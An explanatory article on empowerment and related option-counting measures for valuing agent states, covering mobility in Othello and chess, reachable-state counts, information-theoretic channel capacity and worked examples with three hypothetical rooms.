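# Empowerment and the valuation of reachable states in agent design

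## Judging a state by what the agent could still do from it

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a game-playing program or an animal. People who build artificial agents usually give them a goal and judge situations by it. For a chess program, the good positions are those from which it can win. But an agent may not have a goal yet. A household robot stands idle between orders, and a young animal cannot know what it will need to do next winter. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to rank situations by what the agent could still do from them. The best known of these rankings is empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can determine what it will later observe.

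An agent may have to compare two situations without knowing what it will want later. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) illustrates this with a corkscrew. Most people would say it is better to own one than not, even with no bottle in sight. They are unlikely to have imagined every course their life could take with and without it and compared the results, so they seem to use a shortcut. The same shortcut would explain why nearly everyone would rather be rich than poor, or free than in prison, whatever their plans. Salge and colleagues call the common element preparedness. Everything else being equal, it is better to keep one's options open, or to be where one's actions have the most influence on one's surroundings.

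The argument treats open options as a proxy for preparedness, and preparedness as a proxy for later success, which in biology means survival and reproduction. Either proxy can fail. A corkscrew costs money and takes up room in a drawer, and a person who never drinks wine gains nothing from it, so the argument depends heavily on the condition "everything else being equal". Salge and colleagues present the link to biological success as a hypothesis and say that the work up to 2013 does not settle it.

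The advice to keep options open is older than any measure of them. Near the end of *On Constructing a Reality* (1973), a lecture on perception, von Foerster told his audience to "act always so as to increase the number of choices." He offered this as ethics, and in a later talk, *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (1991), he added that ethics is something a person can only tell himself, so he probably didn't have a rule for machines in mind. He never explained how to count choices. *happy 105th birthday heinz* (2016), a tribute, takes him to mean viable alternatives that suit the context, not just any options. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, of the University of Hertfordshire, turned the idea into a quantity in two 2005 papers, *Empowerment* and *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They saw the same pattern in a bacterium near sugar, a high-ranking chimpanzee, a person with savings and an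 Othello player with many available moves, in that all of them have more they could do next.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard format for describing situations precisely enough to compare them is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning explains in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Time is divided into steps. At each step the agent is in some state, a complete description of its situation at that moment, and picks one of the actions available there. The world then moves to a next state, which may depend partly on chance, so for every state s and action a the model includes the probability p(s′ | s, a) of arriving in each next state s′. For any one state and action, these transition probabilities add up to 1.

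A state is complete if it includes everything about the past that affects the future, so that someone who knows the state could not predict any better by also knowing the history. This is called the Markov property. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action.

The chapter's example is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, if the charge is low, go back to its base and recharge. A search that begins on a low charge leaves the battery low with probability β and runs it flat with probability 1 − β, in which case somebody has to rescue the robot. The goal is expressed as a reward, a number that the agent receives at each step. The robot receives one for every can and minus three for a rescue. The natural value of a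 state is then the total reward that the agent can expect from there on if it acts well.

Without the rewards, an agent that has no goal can use only the list of states, the actions and the transition probabilities. A full battery still looks like the better state to be in, but counting the available actions doesn't explain why. That count favors a low battery, for which the chapter lists three actions, over a high one, for which it lists only two because recharging a full battery would be foolish.

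Valuing states in this way requires choosing a horizon, which is the number of steps ahead that the measure covers. A corkscrew makes no difference to most people over the next five minutes, but it might over the next year.

One also has to decide which results count as different. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The same page lies open afterwards, so the results differ only if they include what the reader feels and sees while turning it. They go by the agent's own sensors, so a difference that the agent can never perceive does not count. From here on, "outcome" means the future state at the end of the horizon, or the part of it that the agent's sensors register.

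Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, contrast two questions that an agent without an external reward might face: what would be a good thing to do, and what would be a good state to be in? Artificial curiosity addresses the first question. A curious agent gets an internal reward for meeting something new that it can learn, so its reward depends on what it has already experienced. An agent that judges states by their options considers only the futures it could reach from them, so it can have a reason to prefer one state to another even when there is nothing left to learn.

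To choose an action, the agent needs a rule as well as a ranking of states. For instance, it could check where each available action leads and take the one that leads to the best-ranked state. The agent doesn't have to use its options once it has them, because the ranking depends on what it could do from a state, whether or not it ever does it.

### Uncertainty, information and channels

Counting an agent's options is easy when every action has its intended effect, but harder when actions sometimes go wrong. For those cases, the researchers borrowed from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study communication. It measures information in bits, where one bit is the amount of information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely.

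Entropy is the average uncertainty about something before one looks. An event of probability p brings −log₂ p bits of surprise when it happens, so rare events surprise more. Entropy is the average of that surprise over all the possible values x of an uncertain quantity X:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

With a fair coin, heads and tails each have probability 1/2 and each gives 1 bit of information, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, tails gives 3.32 bits but is rare, heads gives only 0.15, and the average drops to 0.47 bits. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. A fair eight-sided die has an entropy of 3 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which face came up.

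Often one quantity tells something about another. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once one knows X. Mutual information is the amount by which the uncertainty has shrunk:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Let X be the result of a fair coin toss and Y a photograph of that result. Someone who has seen neither has 1 bit of uncertainty about Y. Seeing the coin removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between X and Y is 1 bit. If Y is instead the toss of another coin, seeing the first coin removes none of the uncertainty about Y, and the mutual information is zero.

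A channel is a table of probabilities that links what goes in to what comes out. Imagine a sender who transmits a 0 or a 1 over a poor line, and a line that flips the symbol one time in ten:

| Sent | Received 0 | Received 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If she sends both symbols equally often, both also arrive equally often, and H(Y) is 1 bit. Someone who knows which symbol she sent is still as unsure which one arrived as about the lopsided coin above, so H(Y|X) is 0.47 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 0.53 bits. If she instead sends 0 nine times in ten, the same line carries only 0.21 bits, because the receiver could have guessed most of the message in advance. If she sends only zeros, it carries no information.

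Mutual information thus depends on the sender's habits as well as on the line. Channel capacity takes the habits out, by assuming the best ones:

C = max I(X;Y), over all choices of the input probabilities p(x)

The sender does best on this line by using both symbols equally often. The received symbol has at most 1 bit of uncertainty, and the noise removes 0.47 bits whatever the sender does, so the capacity is 0.53 bits.

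A line's capacity depends on how reliably its input determines its output. A line that flips every symbol has a capacity of 1 bit, since the receiver can flip each one back. A line that flips half of them at random has a capacity of zero. Half of the symbols still arrive correctly, but the receiver would get as many right by tossing a coin.

The capacity of 0.53 bits describes what a sender can achieve over many uses of the line. Each symbol still arrives wrong one time in ten. She could send every symbol three times and let the receiver take the majority, which would cut the errors to about 3 in 100 at a third of the speed. Better codes can make errors as rare as she likes while she sends at any rate below 0.53 bits per transmitted symbol. An agent that acts only once cannot reduce its errors this way.

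Klyubin and colleagues also point out that mutual information is the same in both directions and implies nothing about causes. A barometer reading carries information about tomorrow's rain, but nobody can stop the rain by turning the needle. Capacity, by contrast, is defined on the assumption that somebody can set the input at will. A channel from an agent's actions to its outcomes must therefore describe what happens when the agent freely picks each action. A record of which actions and outcomes occurred together may mislead, because something else could have caused both.

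### Three rooms

This small made-up example compares the measures. An agent can be in one of three rooms, each of which is a state. The horizon is one step, so the agent takes a single action and then sees which of eight possible outcomes results. The outcomes are numbered 1 to 8 and can be pictured as places where the agent might be next. Each table below gives the channel from one room's actions to the outcomes, and every row adds up to 1.

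In the lottery room, each of the eight actions, A to H, leads to any of the eight outcomes with equal probability. All eight rows are identical, so showing one is enough.

| Lottery room | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any action, A to H | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

An agent here can take many actions and may end up in many different states, but its choice of action does not affect which state it reaches.

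In the unreliable room, the agent has four actions, each with a different intended outcome. An action usually produces that outcome. When it doesn't, the other three outcomes are equally likely.

| Unreliable room | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
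| Action D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three-door room also has four actions, and their outcomes are deterministic. Actions C and D lead through the same door.

| Three-door room | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Action C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
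| Action D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent has to pick a room before it learns which outcome it needs. If it knew that it would need outcome 6, it should pick the three-door room. For outcome 3, the unreliable room is the best choice. Outcome 8 is possible only in the lottery room, and reaching it there takes luck.

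## Counting moves and reachable states

The simplest way to rank states by what an agent could do next is to count the moves available in each. Board game players call this number mobility. Programmers used it decades before anyone defined empowerment, so there is a long record of where it works and fails.

### Mobility in Othello and chess

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. The discs are black on one side and white on the other. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one the player already has, and the player then flips the trapped discs to their own color. A player with no legal move loses the turn. Whoever has more discs at the end wins.

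Capturing as many discs as possible on every move is a poor strategy in Othello. Rosenbloom's *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* describes a January 1981 tournament game between his program Iago and another program, The Moor. After 30 moves, The Moor led by 32 discs to 2 but had almost no freedom left in choosing its moves. Iago kept limiting it to a few moves, all of them bad whenever possible, and won by 51 discs to 13.

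A player can also run out of legal moves. An earlier version of Iago, which valued each disc by the square it stood on, lost to Hiroshi Inoue, then the world champion. Near the end, Inoue made six moves in a row because Iago had no legal moves.

Mobility matters in Othello because players may not pass when they have a legal move. A player with few moves may therefore have to make a harmful one, and having more moves makes it more likely that at least one is good.

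Iago compares the players' move counts, p for itself and o for the opponent, with this formula:

mobility score = 1000 × (p − o) / (p + o + 2)

A lead of 4 moves to 1 scores 428, and a lead of 15 to 11 scores 142. An opponent with one move is much closer to trouble than an opponent with eleven, but the plain difference in moves would rank the 15 to 11 lead higher.

In chess, the evidence is statistical. The psychiatrist Eliot Slater (1950), in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, counted legal moves in master games played between 1914 and 1933. In 78 games that somebody won by move 40, the eventual winners had more moves than the losers throughout, and the gap grew. He then took 380 games in which neither side had won any material by move 20. He scored a White win as +1, a draw as 0 and a Black win as −1, and put White's lead in mobility on a scale from −1 to +1.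 The average result rose almost in a straight line with that lead:

average result = 0.086 + 1.658 × mobility lead

On this line, a mobility lead of 0.1 corresponds to an average result of about +0.25 for White, similar to the +0.27 for being a pawn ahead at move 20.

The relationship is much weaker for individual games. Slater tested different methods of sorting games into wins, draws and losses, and measured their errors in points per hundred games. Random sorting gave 89 error points, which is consistent with counting one point for mistaking a win for a draw and two for mistaking it for a loss. Sorting by mobility at move 20 reduced the total to 63, and adding material reduced it to 55. Slater called this efficiency rather low, although he thought a computer that maximized its lead in mobility might play tolerable strategic chess.

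His figures also don't show that having more moves causes a player to win. A stronger player puts pieces on better squares, which could produce both the extra moves and the win. *Challenging that Mobility is Fundamental*, an article in a computer-games journal, accepts that mobility is correlated with winning but disputes that it is fundamental. A program that only maximizes the difference in moves will also tend to give checks that achieve nothing, because a check leaves the opponent only a few legal replies.

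Iago had a similar weakness. In a tournament game against the program Aldaron, it had eleven legal moves at move 42, but seven of them immediately gave up a corner. Corners are valuable in Othello because nobody can flip a disc on one. Iago's evaluation of its position stayed positive through move 40, then collapsed once its search reached far enough ahead to show that it would have to play one of the bad moves. Iago won 34 to 30, but only because Aldaron made a mistake on move 59.

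Rosenbloom concludes that a player needs acceptable moves, but admits that he can't define "acceptable" rigorously. He considers adding a second count that excludes moves that immediately surrender a corner, which he can do because he knows how Othello is won. His program, Iago, also evaluates the stability of discs along the edges, giving it roughly five times the weight of current mobility.

Even a count of good moves covers only the present turn. Iago therefore also estimates potential mobility, for example by counting the opponent's discs that lie next to empty squares, because each such disc might allow a capture later. When Rosenbloom had Iago analyze the second game of the 1980 world championship, every lead in legal moves followed a peak in potential mobility. Chess programmers have a more direct way of looking ahead, which the Chessprogramming wiki calls "progressive mobility" and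 which is based on the squares a piece could reach in two or more moves.

### Reachable states and their distances

Even without an opponent, counting moves has a problem because different actions may have the same result, as Klyubin and colleagues point out. For example, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe the taxi problem, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid collects a passenger and drives to a destination. The taxi has six actions: four directions, pick up and drop off. All six are available everywhere, even though driving into a wall or trying to pick up a passenger who isn't there does nothing. Mobility is therefore six in every state, so it can't rank them.

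The reachable-state count is the number of distinct states the agent can reach within the horizon, excluding its starting state. With a one-step horizon, the taxi can reach four other states from an open cell in the middle of the grid. It can reach two from a corner with two open sides, or three if the passenger is waiting there, because picking up the passenger changes the state. With a three-step horizon, the taxi has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 action sequences, but from the center they lead to at most 20 other cells.

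The result depends on the horizon. Suppose an agent lives in a corridor of five cells and can move one cell at a time. The table gives the number of states it can reach for three horizons, followed by two measures that account for distance.

| Starting cell | Within 1 step | Within 2 steps | Within 4 steps | Closeness centrality | Average reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
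| Next to the end | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

A horizon of one step is too short to separate the middle cell from its neighbors. In four steps the agent can reach every cell from any starting cell, so all the cells tie. A horizon of two steps gives the most informative ranking here, but only because the corridor has five cells.

Closeness centrality needs no horizon. It comes from the study of graphs, which consist of nodes and the links between them. Here each state is a node, and a link leads from one state to another if a single action can take the agent there. Let d(s, t) be the smallest number of steps from state s to state t, and let N be the number of states. Then

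closeness of s = (N − 1) / Σ d(s, t), adding up over all other states t

Closeness is one divided by a state's average distance to the other states. The middle of the corridor is two, one, one and two steps from the other cells, so its closeness is 4/6. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, report that earlier work found a strong correlation between empowerment and closeness in worlds where both measures apply. But if some state is out of reach, the distance to it is infinite, so the closeness is zero however many other states are nearby.

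Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use a measure without that defect. They wanted to discourage agents from doing irreversible damage on the way to a goal, such as breaking a vase that stands in the way. They define the reachability of state t from state s as

R(s; t) = max E[γ^N], over all policies

In this formula, N is the number of steps a policy takes to get from s to t, E is the average over chance, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a state one step away contributes 0.9, a state two steps away contributes 0.81, and an unreachable state contributes 0. The last column of the table averages this quantity over all five cells, including the agent's current cell. As γ approaches 1, distance matters less, and reachability approaches the agent's highest achievable probability of ever getting to t.

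Krakovna and colleagues penalize an agent for making states harder to reach, rather than rewarding it for high average reachability. They compare how reachable each state is from the agent's current state with how reachable it is from a baseline, the state the agent would be in if it had just done nothing. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all states. States that became easier to reach don't offset those that became harder to reach, so an agent can't make up for breaking a vase by unlocking a door.

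They also define a version that gives partial credit for getting close to a state. An agent that reaches a state at distance δ from the target gets credit of e^−δ instead of zero. Someone has to supply the measure of distance between states.

### An argument for counting

Economists have asked a similar question about people: how much freedom of choice does a set of options offer? One could expect the answer to depend on what the options are. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that under three plausible conditions only the number of options can matter. The conditions are:

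- Any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom, since neither leaves anything to choose.
- A set of two options offers more freedom than either of those options alone.
- If the same new option becomes available in two sets, their ranking stays the same. It also stays the same if an option that both sets contain disappears from both.

For the proof, suppose the options are ways of getting to work. The train alone offers the same freedom as the bicycle alone. Adding the bus to both preserves the tie, so train and bus tie with bicycle and bus. The bus alone also ties with the car alone, so adding the bicycle to both shows that bicycle and bus tie with bicycle and car. Train and bus must then tie with bicycle and car, although the two sets have no option in common. The same steps show that all sets of three options tie with one another, then all sets of four, and so on.

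It remains to show that larger sets rank higher. Train and bus offer more freedom than the train alone. Adding the bicycle to both sets leaves that ranking unchanged, so all three options offer more freedom than the train and bicycle. Repeating this step shows that adding an option to any set increases freedom. Given a larger and a smaller set, one can remove options from the larger until the sizes match. Each removal reduces freedom, so the larger set ranks above the smaller one.

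Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the conditions to find out which one contributes most to the result. He allowed an extra option to leave freedom unchanged instead of requiring an increase, and he dropped the requirement about removing options. As long as all single options still tie, the only possible rankings count options up to some limit. Someone who ranked this way might say that fifty breakfast cereals offer no more freedom than ten. If the limit is one, all sets tie.

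The condition that single options tie is also the easiest to dispute. A person who can only take a comfortable train has no choice, and neither does one who can only walk forty miles, but few people would call them equally free. If single options tie, adding the forty-mile walk to a set counts as much as adding any other option. Likewise, two buses that leave a minute apart on the same route count as much as a bus and a train. Foster mentions a proposal to measure how much the options differ instead of counting them.

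Pattanaik and Xu themselves call simply counting options "naive". Foster defends it only when nothing is known about the options except that they are different. He argues that if a person's preferences are known, anyone who wants to ignore them has to explain why. His defense fits an agent without a goal fairly well, since such an agent has no preferences to ignore.

But the theorem doesn't specify what counts as an option. It supports mobility if options are actions and the reachable-state count if they are states. It also assumes that a person who chooses an option gets it. Foster cites the economist Walter Bossert for the objection that the whole approach doesn't account for uncertainty. An agent in the lottery room can't choose outcome 5, so the room's eight outcomes aren't options in the theorem's sense.

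### Scoring the three rooms

In the three rooms, the horizon is one step, so the reachable states are the outcomes that have some chance of occurring. The first two rows of this table give the ordinary counts, and the other rows are attempts to improve on them.

| Measure | Lottery room | Unreliable room | Three-door room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Reachable states | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Actions that differ in their effects | 1 | 4 | 3 |
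| States that the agent can be sure to reach | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum of the best probabilities | 1 | 2.8 | 3 |

Both ordinary counts rank the lottery room first by a wide margin, although the agent's actions there make no difference. The counts go wrong in four separate ways.

Actions C and D in the three-door room lead through the same door, but mobility counts both. Counting reachable states instead counts that door once, which lowers the score from 4 to 3. Nearly identical states still count separately unless someone supplies a measure of how different they are.

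Counting reachable states can mistake chance for choice. The lottery room has eight reachable states, but luck determines which one the agent reaches. The same error can occur in a game without randomness, such as Othello, where the positions a player could reach within three moves include many that a competent opponent would never allow. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that actions with the same effects amount to a single action. Counting this way reduces the lottery room's score to 1, because all eight actions have the same outcome probabilities. But if the probabilities for each action differed even slightly, the score would return to 8.

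Counting reachable states ignores how reliably the agent can reach them. The unreliable room's count would still be 4 if its actions worked 97% of the time instead of 70%, or even if they worked only 25% of the time, when all four actions would be identical and the agent would have no influence. Counting only the states that the agent can be certain of reaching would instead give the unreliable room a zero, the same as the lottery room.

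The last row of the table uses probabilities instead of a yes or no for each state. It takes the probability of each outcome under the action most likely to reach it, and adds these up. This is the reachability measure of Krakovna and colleagues, summed over the eight outcomes and without the discount, which would be the same for all of them here. The unreliable room scores 4 × 0.7 = 2.8. The lottery room scores 8 × 0.125 = 1, the lowest possible score, since the agent always ends up somewhere. Small changes in the probabilities now cause only small changes in the score. The sum fixes the problems with duplicates, chance and reliability, but it is no longer a count, and it requires knowing the probabilities.

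**These counts don't measure worth.** If outcome 7 in the three-door room were a fall down a flight of stairs, every score in the table would be the same. No better count can fix this, because the channel from actions to outcomes doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. Foster raises the possibility of giving each option a weight and adding up the weights, but the weights would have to come from somewhere else. In Othello they can come from the rules for winning, as with the moves that give up a corner, but an agent that doesn't yet have a goal needs another source.

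Despite these faults, counting requires no probabilities, only a list of the legal moves or of which states lead to which, and anyone can check the result by hand. It usually takes little computing time too, although whether that time is significant depends on what else a program has to do. In Iago, counting one player's legal moves took 3.4 milliseconds per position, and everything else in the evaluation took half a millisecond.

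Counting works best in games and puzzles where each action has only one possible result. Jung and colleagues call mobility a powerful heuristic in many games of this kind. An agent acting alone in such a world can reliably get to any reachable state, so the remaining problems are that different actions may lead to the same state and that some states are worth more than others. Counting distinct states solves the first problem. Empowerment here is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about, so it ranks states in the same order as that count.

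## Empowerment as the information that actions can carry into future states

Counting reachable states works when an agent always gets the result it chooses. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a measure that also covers worlds where one action can have several results. They treat the agent's actions as a message it sends through the world to its own sensors. The more a later sensor reading could reveal about which actions the agent took, the more influence the agent has.

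### The definition

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its outcomes, starting from a given state s:

empowerment of s = max I(Aⁿ; O), over all choices of p(aⁿ)

The horizon n is the number of actions in the sequence Aⁿ that the agent takes from s. The outcome O is the sensor reading right after the last action. The agent picks a particular sequence aⁿ with probability p(aⁿ). The formula gives the largest value of I(Aⁿ; O), the mutual information between the sequence and the outcome, that any choice of these probabilities can achieve.

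The channel describes how the world responds to the agent's actions, and its table now has one row for each action sequence. For an agent with five actions and a three-step horizon, the table has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 rows. The calculation treats each row as a single action.

The 2005 formula doesn't fix the starting state, so it describes an agent's situation in general. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) also gives a version for one specific state, which is the version needed to rank states.

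Empowerment measures what an agent could do, so its calculation ignores how the agent normally behaves. This is like taking out the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. A random source, independent of everything else, then picks the action sequence. If the outcome depends on the sequence, the actions must have caused the dependence, because nothing else could have influenced both.

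### Variety minus unpredictability

Mutual information is a difference between two entropies, so one can read empowerment as a difference too:

I(Aⁿ; O) = H(O) − H(O | Aⁿ)

The first term is the variety of outcomes the agent produces by varying its actions. The second is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains given the actions. An agent is highly empowered if it can bring about many different outcomes and its choice of actions largely determines which one occurs. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) relates this combination of variety and control to Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle of cybernetics which holds, roughly, that a regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances to counter.

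The first term depends only on how likely each outcome is, so an action that has the same effect as another adds nothing. The second term accounts for luck and unreliable actions. Pure chance makes outcomes more varied and less predictable by the same amount, so the two effects cancel. Making an action more reliable reduces the second term gradually, so empowerment doesn't jump suddenly as a count of actions with different effects does.

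The first term, the entropy of K possible outcomes, is at most log₂ K, and the second term, which is subtracted from it, can't be negative, so empowerment can't exceed log₂ K. Mutual information is symmetric, so empowerment also can't exceed the logarithm of the number of action sequences. Noise and duplication determine how far empowerment falls below these limits.

In a deterministic world, the agent reaches the first ceiling exactly. Each action sequence then has only one outcome, so the second term is zero whatever the agent does, and empowerment is the largest value that H(O) can have. Entropy is the average of log₂(1/p) over the outcomes. An average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average, and the average of 1/p over K outcomes is K, because each outcome contributes p × 1/p = 1. So the entropy is at most log₂ K. The agent can reach this value by choosing one sequence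 for each outcome and using each of these sequences with probability 1/K. Therefore

empowerment = log₂ K, where K is the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach

Salge and colleagues give the same result. K differs slightly from the reachable-state count, which includes every state the agent can reach within the horizon except the starting state. K counts only the states the agent can be in at the end of the horizon, including the starting state if it can end there. In the corridor of five cells, an agent that starts in the middle with a horizon of two steps can end in any of the five cells if it is allowed to wait, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. If it has to move at every step, it can end only in the middle or at one of the two ends, so its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.

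Klyubin and colleagues calculate empowerment on an infinite grid where an agent can move to any of the four adjacent cells or do nothing. After n steps, the agent can be in 2n² + 2n + 1 different cells. Over five steps, it has 3,125 action sequences but only 61 possible final cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits.

### The three rooms in bits

In the lottery room, every action leads to each of the eight outcomes with equal probability. The uncertainty about the outcome is 3 bits whether or not one knows the action, so empowerment is zero.

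In the unreliable room, where actions work 70% of the time, the uncertainty given the action is

0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 3 × 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.360 + 0.997 = 1.357 bits

This figure is the same for all four actions, so the agent can't reduce it by preferring some of them and can only make the outcomes as varied as possible. If it takes each action a quarter of the time, all four outcomes are equally likely and the variety is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the most that four outcomes allow. Empowerment is therefore 2 − 1.357 = 0.643 bits.

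The three-door room is deterministic and has three outcomes, so its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. The agent reaches the maximum if it uses each door a third of the time. If it took all four actions equally often, it would go through the shared door half the time, and the outcome would carry only 1.5 bits. Tables without such symmetry need a numerical search for the best probabilities, usually with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

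Raising 2 to the power of the empowerment in bits gives an effective number of options, which is easier to compare with counts. This is the number of outcomes that a perfectly reliable agent would need in order to have the same empowerment.

| | Lottery room | Unreliable room | Three-door room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of outcomes, in bits | 3 | 2 | 1.585 |
| Uncertainty given the action, in bits | 3 | 1.357 | 0 |
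| Empowerment, in bits | 0 | 0.643 | 1.585 |
| Effective number of options | 1 | 1.56 | 3 |
| Reachable states | 8 | 4 | 3 |

The rooms now rank in the reverse of their order by reachable states, but this ranking depends on how often actions in the unreliable room work. If they worked 97% of the time, that room would have 1.76 bits of empowerment and rank first. It overtakes the three-door room at about 94%.

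The unreliable room's empowerment is only 0.643 bits, or 1.56 options, although the agent gets what it wants there seven times in ten. The sum of the best probabilities, the last of the improved counts, is 2.8 for the same room. A room with two perfectly reliable actions that lead to different outcomes would have a higher empowerment, 1 bit, but a lower sum, 2, so the two measures rank the rooms in opposite order. An agent that needs one particular outcome, once, can't spread a message over many uses of the channel as a sender can, so the sum is closer to what the agent cares about.

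Being able to tell actions apart by their results is also weaker than controlling the results. Suppose one action leads to outcome 1 or 2 on a coin toss, and another leads to outcome 3 or 4 in the same way. Each outcome can follow from only one action, so empowerment is 1 bit, the same as for two actions that each have a different, certain outcome. But the agent can't choose outcome 1 over outcome 2. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, point out that empowerment is highest whenever the actions lead to non-overlapping sets of observations, however many observations each set contains.

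### A score for the state, whatever the agent does

Empowerment is calculated from the action probabilities that give the maximum, but the agent need not choose its actions with those probabilities. An agent in the three-door room that needs outcome 6 should take action B every time. Its actions then carry no information because they are predictable, but the room's empowerment is still 1.585 bits. Klyubin and colleagues say that an agent should follow the maximizing probabilities if it wants to get as much information as possible into its sensors, but few agents have a reason to do that.

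*Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) calls the imagined action sequences "probing actions" and stresses that the agent never carries them out. They serve only to give a state its value. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) likewise treats empowerment as a property of a body in its surroundings, which a particular controller may use well or badly. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls this original quantity "potential empowerment" to distinguish it from the influence that a given set of skills actually has.

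### Which differences count

In the deterministic result, "distinguishable" means distinguishable by the agent's own sensors. An agent that can take a hundred actions but perceives the same result every time has no control, by Klyubin and colleagues' definition. A neurosurgeon, for instance, might notice that a patient can make a certain neuron fire, but this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives any effect of it, directly or indirectly.

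Klyubin and colleagues tested how much the sensor matters by placing a box on their endless grid. In one version the box was fixed and blocked the agent's way, and in another the agent could push it. They calculated five-step empowerment for each starting cell, once with a sensor that registered the positions of both agent and box, and once with one that registered only the agent's.

| | Sensor includes the box | Sensor leaves out the box |
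|---|---|---|
| Fixed box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.86 to 5.93 bits |
| Pushable box | 5.93 to 7.79 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |

A fixed box makes a few cells harder to reach, so an agent near it has slightly fewer possible outcomes whether or not it perceives the box. A pushable box doesn't block the agent. An agent that perceives it can reach the same cells as before and also leave the box in different places, which raises the number of outcomes from the best starting cell from 61 to about 221. An agent that doesn't perceive the pushable box gains nothing from it. The same formula applies in all four cases, with no special term for boxes.

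The same flexibility means that an empowerment value in bits is meaningless unless the sensor is specified. Takahashi and Hayashi ask researchers to state whether they measure the outcome by the agent's sensors or by the full state of the environment, which is usually available only in a simulation. They also warn about continuous quantities. If a robot could place its arm with perfect precision and a sensor could register its position to any number of decimal places, the arm would have infinitely many distinguishable positions, and empowerment could be infinite. Noise in real sensors keeps the value finite. In a simulation without noise, researchers have to decide how far apart two positions must be to count as different.

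### Fixed sequences and reactions

The original definition is open loop, meaning the agent fixes its whole action sequence in advance and observes nothing until the end. To see what this leaves out, suppose an agent has a horizon of two steps. In the first step it can only wait while a lamp turns red or green at random. In the second it presses one of two buttons. If the lamp is red, the left button opens door 1 and the right button opens door 2. If the lamp is green, it is the other way round. The outcome is the door that opens.

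If an agent has to choose its button in advance, either door is equally likely to open whichever button it chooses, so its open-loop empowerment is zero. An agent that first looks at the lamp to see which button opens which door can open whichever door it likes. Closed-loop empowerment lets each action depend on what the agent has observed so far. The agent chooses between ways of reacting instead of fixed sequences of actions, and in this example its closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit.

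Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that closing the loop, so that the agent can react to what it observes as it acts, would greatly increase computation but make little difference in most scenarios. Tiomkin and colleagues, who include two of the 2013 group, later studied a case where it does make a difference. They still find that open-loop empowerment works well in a wide variety of situations, but argue that it underestimates the agent's control when random disturbances can push the agent into a situation it can't reverse. On a windy bridge, one of their test worlds, a walker who follows a fixed sequence of steps gets largely random results because she can't correct for a gust, whereas she could steer back if she watched her feet. They call their closed-loop version process empowerment, and show that it equals the open-loop value in a deterministic world, where the agent can predict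 everything it will observe.

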